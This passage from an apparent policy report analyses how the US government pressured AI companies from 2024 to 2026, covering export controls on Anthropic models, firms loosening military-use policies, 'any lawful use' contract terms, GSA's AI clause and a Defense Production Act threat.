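On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls on both models.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

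The first two commitments respond to the security concern. The promise about future models goes beyond fixing one flaw in Fable, so the government did use the order as leverage, whatever its original motive. It gained influence over releases that the law does not otherwise require companies to clear with it. Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

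OpenAI accepted similar limits without receiving an order. In late June the administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI complied, although its chief executive Sam Altman said the process was not "optimal". In July, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary system. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

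Such pressure can also hurt the government that applies it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a warning against depending on a single supplier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". If foreign customers move to Chinese models that they can download and run themselves, the United States loses sales and leverage.

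### Was a licence ever tied to a use restriction?

There is no public evidence that the government made an export licence depend on dropping a use restriction. It asked Nvidia and AMD for money, and the reported terms for Anthropic included nothing about mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The stated complaint about Fable was that its safeguards were too weak, whereas the Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's limits on military use.

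Some observers still suspected retaliation. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the administration had singled out Anthropic while other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion the day after the order by posting that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense in *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) that the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta", even if the security concern was legitimate.

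But the order came while relations were improving, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using a preview version of Mythos. Lutnick also lifted the controls after 18 days without any reported change to Anthropic's two restrictions. If the government had wanted to remove those restrictions, it gave up strong leverage without getting what it wanted. Hegseth's post shows that he welcomed the order, but not that he caused it.

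The government could still bring up a use restriction in future talks over a model's release, and outsiders might not find out. In November BIS removed the Biden-era control on model weights, so developers cannot use that rule to tell when they need a licence. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its voluntary framework for releasing new models, leaving it unclear even which models the framework covers.

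## Companies that changed policy before being ordered to, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic made its promises to the Commerce Department after the government had cut off its models. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened their limits on military use of AI without any known government order or threat. Some of this may have been anticipatory compliance, which means making a concession to please a government before it orders or threatens anything. But the dates of OpenAI's and Meta's changes fit that explanation poorly.

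### Why a company might concede early

A company sees the government punish someone else, estimates how much it could lose in the same way through cancelled contracts, stalled approvals or lawsuits, and compares that with what it would give up by making a concession. Suppose an executive sees a 5% chance of retaliation that would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, so a $1 million donation that halved the risk would cut that loss by $25 million. The executive can make this calculation without hearing from any official.

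A company that changes its usage policy before being ordered to also has no order to challenge in court, and its customers rarely have grounds to sue the government over the change. The law firm Perkins Coie could sue because Trump had signed an order against it, while eight other firms settled before he had issued any against them.

Companies that change a policy out of fear have good reason not to admit it, since doing so would embarrass the officials they hope to please. A company's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of why it changed its policy, although a company that did not act out of fear might give the same ones.

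### OpenAI removes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version banned using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI didn't announce the change, which became widely known two days later through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

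OpenAI said it had rewritten the page to make it "clearer" and "more readable". Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, later said the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said the military still could not use OpenAI's technology to develop weapons or injure people, but would not say whether the new wording ruled out all military use.

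Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought the new wording left room to support military operations as long as OpenAI did not work directly on weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, saw a shift away from safety and towards "flexibility and compliance with the law".

OpenAI had an obvious commercial motive. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, pointed out that the narrower restriction could open up a lucrative defence market. OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft, was already a major defence contractor. The Pentagon under President Joe Biden was eager to adopt AI, but there is no public sign that it threatened OpenAI.

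### Meta makes an exception for the American military

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models if they follow its acceptable use policy. NDTV reported in November 2024 that the policy forbade projects related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage". Meta kept the ban but made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, explained in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) why the company was letting military agencies use its Llama models. He expected one open-source standard to spread around the world and wanted it to be American rather than Chinese. The partners he named included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI, which was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its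 AI software*, objected that the decision appeared to violate Meta's own policy.

The change also served Meta's interest in open-source AI, as Meyer (2024) noted in the title of *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*. A government that relies on freely downloadable models is less likely to restrict them. If that was Meta's aim, it was trying to influence future regulation, which is close to anticipatory compliance but doesn't require fear of punishment.

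Meyer's article appeared on the morning of election day, 5 November, so Meta had announced its decision before anyone knew that Trump had won. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Anthropic opened its models to American defence and intelligence agencies the same month, through Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic later stood up to the Pentagon, so it is unlikely to have acted out of fear in 2024. The two rivals moved in the same direction within weeks, which suggests that they saw the same opportunity.

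### Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledges

Google published its AI principles in 2018, with a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" and technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The principles expressly allowed military work on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

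Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue on 4 February 2025, fifteen days after Trump's inauguration. In its *Responsible AI* post, it promised instead to follow "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". This allowed Google to weigh the case for building a weapon, which the list had ruled out however useful the weapon seemed.

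The post cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead it. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gave two reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025): that "Western democratic values are under threat", and that many companies now offered capable models, so a refusal by Google would no longer keep the technology from anyone. The second reason has a precedent in the 2018 principles, which told Google to consider whether a technology was unique or generally available.

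The geopolitical reason explains less. Hassabis spoke of better defences against cyberattacks, but the old principles already allowed cybersecurity work for the military. A company could do much more for democratic governments and still refuse to build weapons. Hassabis told Axios he remained opposed to lethal autonomous weapons, which makes it harder to see why Google needed to delete the whole pledge.

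TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reported that when Hassabis joined Google, he obtained its promise never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. Asked whether he had compromised, he answered, "No, I don't think so."

Companies also faced political pressure to keep their pledges. *Letter to Google on AI Principles revisions* (2025), from Senator Markey's office, raised concerns that Google was "seemingly reversing a key promise".

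In the same week, Google scrapped some of its diversity hiring targets. *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025) connected that decision to Trump's new rules for government contractors. No similar rule required contractors to build weapons or drop their AI principles, and there is no public record of an official asking Google to do either.

### Donations to the inauguration

Donations to Trump's second inauguration are further evidence that technology companies wanted to please the new administration. Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025) reported from an official filing that his inaugural committee raised a record $239 million, against $107 million for his first inauguration. A later filing by the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee (2025) put the total, after refunds, at $240.6 million. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among the donors, and OpenAI's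 Sam Altman gave $1 million.

A table in Public Citizen's *Corporations and Billionaires Funnel Millions Into Trump Inauguration Committee* lists some donors' reasons. Altman said that Trump would "lead our country into the age of AI" and that he himself was eager to help. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave $1 million and wanted to "be a good partner to the administration".

Companies often donate to inaugurations, so a change in the amount is more informative than the donation itself. The cable company Charter gave $250,000 to Trump's fund in 2017, $350,000 to Biden's and $1 million to Trump's second. But a company could give more because it hopes for favours or because it fears punishment. Meta had grounds for both, and it donated $1 million after Trump had threatened to jail its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for life (Fortune, 2024).

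### Settling lawsuits they were likely to win

Trump had sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for suspending his accounts after his supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Legal experts gave him little chance, according to Ortutay and Liedtke (2025), in *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle lawsuit over Trump's account suspension*. A judge had already rejected his claim against Twitter, and his appeal was pending. All three companies nevertheless settled after he won the 2024 election:

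| Company | Settled | Amount | Where most of the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | January 2025 | $25 million | $22 million for Trump's presidential library |
| X (formerly Twitter) | February 2025 | About $10 million, according to unnamed sources | Not disclosed |
| Google (YouTube) | September 2025 | $24.5 million | $22 million for a White House ballroom |

The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Trump raised the Meta lawsuit at a dinner with Zuckerberg in November 2024 and suggested that they resolve it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump made resolving it a condition of Zuckerberg being "brought into the tent", according to WBJB (2025), a public radio station. Meta was responding to jawboning by a president-elect.

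Google declined to give its reasons for settling and did not admit liability. It settled a week before a scheduled hearing, at a time when a judge in one of the Justice Department's antitrust cases could still have forced it to sell its advertising exchange, as Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay $24.5 Million to End Trump Jan. 6 Ban Lawsuit* (2025) pointed out. The payment was less than 0.001% of the market value of Google's parent company, so even a slight improvement in its relations with the government could have justified the expense.

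Fear is a poor explanation for X's settlement, because its owner, Elon Musk, had been a major contributor to Trump's campaign and was working for the administration at the time.

### Meta ends fact-checking

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers "politically biased" and said it was time to put "free expression" first, according to the Free Speech Center's *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes*. He also moved the content moderation team from California to Texas.

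A reporter asked Trump that day whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats. "Probably," Trump said, according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). Trump had an interest in looking powerful and could not know what Zuckerberg was thinking, so this is weak evidence. Lina Khan, still chair of the FTC, which was suing both Meta and Amazon, thought it natural that the companies would seek "some type of sweetheart deal" from the next administration. The lawsuit gave Meta a motive, but Zuckerberg may also have meant what he said about bias.

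### Apple and Google remove apps that track immigration agents

ICEBlock was an iPhone app for anonymously reporting sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. On 2 October 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Fortune (2025) reported that Apple removed it within hours. Bondi said the app put officers at risk, and Apple also cited "safety risks". Developers and users of such apps said they had a First Amendment right to record what ICE was doing in their neighbourhoods.

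Google removed a similar app the same day for breaking its rules, but said the Justice Department had not approached it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps* (2025). If that is true, Google, unlike Apple, was not complying with a demand. It may have been applying its ordinary rules, or it may have seen what Bondi said about Apple and expected a similar demand.

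Whether the government forced a company's decision matters in court. Joshua Aaron, who created ICEBlock, quoted Bondi's statement in his *Amended Complaint* (2026) as an admission that the government had coerced Apple. The government answered in the *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that Aaron had not established standing, the right to bring the claim. Standing generally requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant caused the harm, which is difficult when a private company made the final decision.

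Two other plaintiffs had some success in April 2026, when Judge Jorge Alonso in Illinois held that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple and Facebook into removing an app and a Facebook group used to share information about ICE (Reason, *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms*, 2026). Their claim depended largely on his finding that officials "demanded, rather than requested" the removals (quoted in MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools*).

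### How to tell fear from preference

Timing is the best public evidence of whether companies changed their AI policies in anticipation of pressure from the Trump administration. OpenAI changed its policy a year before Trump returned to office, and Meta announced its exception before he was elected, so only Google's timing fits that explanation. Google was also vulnerable to pressure because it had antitrust cases pending and government contracts to protect. But it had the same commercial reasons to seek defence work as its rivals, which had already loosened their policies.

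The settlements are better evidence of political pressure than the changes to AI policy. Dropping a ban on military work opens a market, so a company might do it willingly under any president. Paying $25 million to settle a lawsuit it would probably have won earns a company nothing from customers, though it may also settle to avoid legal fees and distraction.

Internal documents could show much more about why a company changed its policy, especially if executives wrote them before the decision. Notes about a lost Pentagon contract would point to commercial demand, and notes about an antitrust case or an angry president would point to fear. Public explanations can't replace such records. For example, when Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, it officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed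 that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

That episode appears in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), the most detailed testimony from inside one of these companies. Alexander Turner, a research scientist, campaigned against a military deal without firm limits and resigned after Google signed one in April 2026. In a memo the month before, he predicted that Google would give in, citing its government contracts, its antitrust exposure and its record of complying when less was at stake. Senior managers disagreed, saying that the leadership cared about the issue and wouldn't sign.

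Turner's prediction was right, but someone who thought Google simply wanted the Pentagon's business would have predicted the same thing. Turner also took no part in Google's decision to remove its pledges in February 2025, and was writing about 2026, when the Pentagon was openly pressing AI companies to drop their limits. The memo is therefore better evidence of the pressures on Google than of its reasons for removing the pledges.

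If fear drove the changes, companies with large government contracts or pending antitrust cases should have conceded sooner and given up more than similar companies without them. Companies that acted out of fear should also restore their old restrictions once the threat passes, while those that changed their minds about defence work, or came to depend on the income, would keep the new policies.

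## The "any lawful use" contract term, July 2025 to February 2026

By early 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic had all allowed more military work but kept some limits on it. The Pentagon then became a large customer, which gave it influence over those limits. An agency that writes the same term into all its AI contracts has a lot of bargaining power, because a vendor that rejects the term loses every sale to that agency.

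### The July 2025 agreements

By July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's agreement was to last two years and covered the use of AI across the department, according to the August 2026 order by Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

The agreement left Anthropic's two restrictions in place. While they applied, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated the restrictions as a security risk at that stage.

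### The "Woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the model.

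Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending one. Agencies must also ask vendors for:

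- the acceptable use policy
- the model's documentation, such as a summary of its training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

An agency that wants more information can ask which kinds of output the vendor's safety filters block. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

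The guidance gives agencies every vendor's use policy, but it doesn't tell vendors to change their restrictions. A footnote lets agencies use what vendors disclose to compare bids, if they state this in the call for bids. An agency could therefore mark down a bidder whose policy forbids something the agency wants to do.

Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to follow the principles there too. The order therefore had little direct effect on the classified networks where the Pentagon used Claude.

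### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth closed that gap on 9 January 2026 with a six-page memorandum, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). One paragraph bars models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and says the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

To achieve this, Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for model objectivity, which would become a primary criterion for buying models. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The memorandum doesn't name any company or identify which existing restrictions had caused trouble.

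Its general argument is for speed. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. Checking each vendor's policy before each new use would slow deployment.

Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises defence contractors, saw the conflict at once. Its *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) warned of tension with vendors' acceptable use policies and safety guardrails, and suggested that companies might need separate products for military and commercial customers. Anthropic already had a separate product, Claude Gov, but it came with the kind of usage policy that the memorandum targeted.

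### What the clause changes

An "any lawful use" term replaces the vendor's own limits on use with those set by law. In practice, the agency's own lawyers decide whether a planned use is legal, and on classified work the vendor may never learn that the question came up.

Purchased location data is a good example because the law on it is unsettled. Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. It did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records instead. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant. The agency's own rules required staff to get special permission to search the American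 records, which they had received five times in two and a half years.

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys a year of location records for 5 million phones in the United States and wants a model to analyse them. The table gives the most plausible reading of each wording in this case.

| Task | With a ban on mass surveillance of Americans | With an "any lawful use" term |
|---|---|---|
| Trace one phone belonging to a suspected foreign spy | Probably allowed, since there is a single target | Allowed, if the agency has authority for the investigation |
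| Work out the home, workplace and habits of every phone's owner | Forbidden | Allowed, if the agency's lawyers think it is legal to buy the data and use it this way |
| List everyone who went to a protest | Forbidden | Doubtful, because the Privacy Act restricts records of how people use their First Amendment rights |

The wording matters most for the second task. If an analyst needed an hour to profile each phone's owner, the whole file would take 2,500 analysts about a year. Nobody would have attempted that, so the law had little need to forbid it. A language model could make it practical. Anthropic made roughly this point when it told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

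The best reply is that Congress should fill gaps in the law, since voters can remove its members but not a software company's executives. The scope of an "any lawful use" term also narrows or widens as the law changes. If Congress banned agencies from buying location data, the contract would stop covering the practice the same day, without renegotiation. This reply is weaker until Congress acts, because in the meantime the contract permits whatever the government's lawyers approve.

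The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a later administration memorandum, dated 6 June 2026, that bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. However, the ban doesn't apply if the agency's lawyers consider the analysis lawful and a senior official authorises it.

The clause has a similar effect on weapons. Defense One (2026) took it to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Hegseth's memorandum also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Unlike an "any lawful use" term, a vendor's ban would still restrict the Pentagon after such a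 change in policy, for as long as the contract lasted.

### The negotiation with Anthropic

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic for this term before Hegseth made it standard. In autumn 2025 they began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon said Anthropic would have to remove all its usage restrictions. The Pentagon wanted a provision letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

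Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The judge described these emails as substantive.

Amodei's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. In a 15 January email, he added that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Manufacturers often warn customers about what a product can't safely do, and a restriction based on reliability can end once the product improves.

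The limit on surveillance was harder to present as an engineering judgement. Anthropic did make the technical point that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But its main concern was that the law had not caught up with AI, which would be true even if the model worked perfectly. The company also told the court that giving up the limits it considered essential would "contradict our deeply held values". So at least one of the two restrictions rested on a political judgement as well as an engineering one, which made it more open to the Pentagon's main objection.

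#### The objection to a veto

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Congress and the president set those limits and answer to voters for them. If Anthropic could add its own limits, every other supplier could too, and commanders would have to check their plans against each company's policies. Michael later complained that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". He described the two bans accurately, since banning something already illegal would have added very little.

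The concern became more concrete during the talks, after an Anthropic executive spoke to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael took the remark as questioning whether the use was proper. The court record doesn't show what the executive was worried about. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

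#### The offer of exceptions

The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic had offered at a meeting on 4 December. Michael said in a court declaration the following March that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the bans. In an earlier memorandum, he had called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

Judge Lin instead read it as an offer by Anthropic to loosen its usage policy by permitting exceptions. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond that policy.

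Both descriptions could fit the same offer. An exception makes a ban less strict, but it also requires a call to the vendor during an operation. Under a flat ban, planners know in advance that they can't use Claude for a task and will prepare an alternative. If they are counting on an exception, they may be refused when a missile is minutes away. Since Anthropic could not block the model, an officer in a hurry could also have used it anyway and argued about the contract afterwards. An exception agreed in advance for defined emergencies would have avoided most of this problem.

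#### The offer to leave

Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the company wanted a veto, because the Pentagon could have escaped both restrictions by changing supplier. The offer was less useful in the short term, since replacing Claude would take months.

Meanwhile, both sides argued their case in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Press reports cited people familiar with the talks, and Michael and Amodei both mentioned in their emails the "noise".

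By 23 February the Pentagon and Anthropic still had no agreement. The Pentagon had more than four months left under Hegseth's memorandum to put the new term into its contracts, so it did not need a quick decision to meet its own deadline. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies can buy through, proposed a similar term for civilian purchases on 6 March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discussed the draft in the context of the Anthropic dispute. But the clause's heading is dated February, so GSA probably started writing it before the talks broke down.

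GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) went further than the wording in Hegseth's memorandum in several ways:

- The government would get an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose".
- The system "must not refuse" to produce answers or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".
- The clause would override any conflicting terms from the vendor.

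The ban on refusals would have applied to the product's behaviour as well as the contract terms. But the draft exempted vendors from having to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would presumably have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its usage policy, but might have been allowed to keep refusals that came from training, like Claude's at the CDC. The draft did not explain how to tell the two apart. It also let an agency and a contractor agree to change the licence for a particular order, so a vendor could still have negotiated a restriction.

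Contractors would have been responsible for AI they did not control. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch for the developer of the AI behind its tool, even though it had clicked to accept that developer's standard terms and could not change them.

Contractors objected, and GSA published a much-revised draft on 17 June. It dropped both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's client alert, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The government would instead have a licence to use commercially available features for the purposes and work set out in each contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*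 (2026) listed this narrower licence among the draft's key protections for contractors.

The same draft made the terms on bias stricter. In March, contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, but in June they had to "ensure" that the model complied. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to record cases in which a model declined a government request, as evidence of technical limits the contractors could not control.

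GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June and reports no return of the "any lawful" licence. GSA also softened the terms on bias, which now require only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. GSA has not said when the formal rulemaking will begin.

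Most people who commented on the final version focused on its terms on bias. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, also thought the clause was much improved, but said it left "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

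The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the final clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict. If the licence remains as narrow as it was in June, a vendor's ban on mass surveillance would rarely conflict with it, because few civilian contracts call for such work. A civilian agency that wants an "any lawful use" term would then have to negotiate one itself.

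## The threat to use the Defense Production Act, February 2026

Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic had stalled by Tuesday 24 February 2026, when Hegseth met Amodei in person. Hegseth brought his deputy Steve Feinberg, the under secretaries for research and acquisition, his chief spokesperson and the department's top lawyer, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on Friday to let the military use Claude as it saw fit, with the exact time reported in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026).

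Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt Claude to the military's needs.

A senior defence official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source said it was cordial and that Hegseth had praised Claude. Hegseth said he would not let any company dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions. He also repeated the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei again denied this, and said the two restrictions had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work.

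Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (Amodei, 2026). He repeated his offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Whether the threats contradict each other

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Many commentators agreed.

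The Pentagon could reasonably argue that it needed Claude and that relying on Anthropic was a risk. Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems, and Anthropic reserved the right to refuse some uses. "We need them and we need them now," a defence official told Axios before the meeting. Hegseth had also presented the threats as alternatives, so he never had to defend both at once.

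This answer works if the risk is that Anthropic might withhold its product, but less well if the risk is that Anthropic might sabotage it, because a department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to build it a new version.

### How priority orders work

President Harry Truman signed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I contains its main powers to compel. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, and to accept such contracts if he finds the companies "capable of their performance". He may also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence.

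The president has delegated these powers to several departments. The Commerce Department handles most industrial goods, and it lets other agencies, including the Pentagon, assign priority ratings to their own orders. The rules are in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

A rated order is marked either DO or DX. DO orders take precedence over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. The order must also name the defence programme it supports, give a delivery date and carry an authorised signature. If the Pentagon placed a DO order for extra Claude capacity by 1 April, and Anthropic could not serve everyone by then, it would have to make commercial customers wait. It would also have to place rated orders with its own suppliers, such as cloud companies, for whatever it needed to fill the Pentagon's order.

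A company must normally accept a rated order, and it can't charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. It has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, with much shorter deadlines in some emergencies. If Anthropic had received a DX order on the Friday of Hegseth's ultimatum, it would have had until 13 March to reply.

### Grounds for refusing

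The rules let a company reject a rated order on five grounds, as long as it doesn't discriminate among customers.

| Ground | How it could apply to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the seller's regular terms of sale or payment | Anthropic could cite its two restrictions, which had always applied to the Pentagon |
| The seller does not supply the item or perform the service | Anthropic could say that it sells no version of Claude without those restrictions |
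| The seller makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | This could protect an internal model that Anthropic had never sold |
| The buyer makes the item itself | Not available, because the US government is exempt |
| The order would break another Commerce Department rule or order under the act | Unlikely to arise |

All five grounds for refusal apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could have overruled a refusal. Hegseth would have needed new authority to do so. Trump could have given it to him by executive order, as he gave the health department control over medical supplies in March 2020.

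Under the U.S. Code (2023), anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under the Act can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so the fine would be negligible for the company, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously.

The act also shields companies from damages for anything that results from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Anthropic had broken a commercial contract to serve the Pentagon first, the customer could not have won damages for it. This makes it safer to comply first and sue afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thought Anthropic would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary order blocking the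 demand.

### Biden's reporting duty

The government had already used the act on AI developers, but only to obtain information. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on the training of their most powerful models, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. The reporting requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

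Biden's order relied on Title VII of the act, which lets the government gather information from industry. Companies had to tell the government about their models but did not have to supply or change them. Republicans still called this "overreach". Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term in January 2025.

The precedent makes it harder to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all, but it gives little support to a Title I order. The power to ask a company what it makes is much narrower than the power to decide what it must sell.

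### Three possible demands

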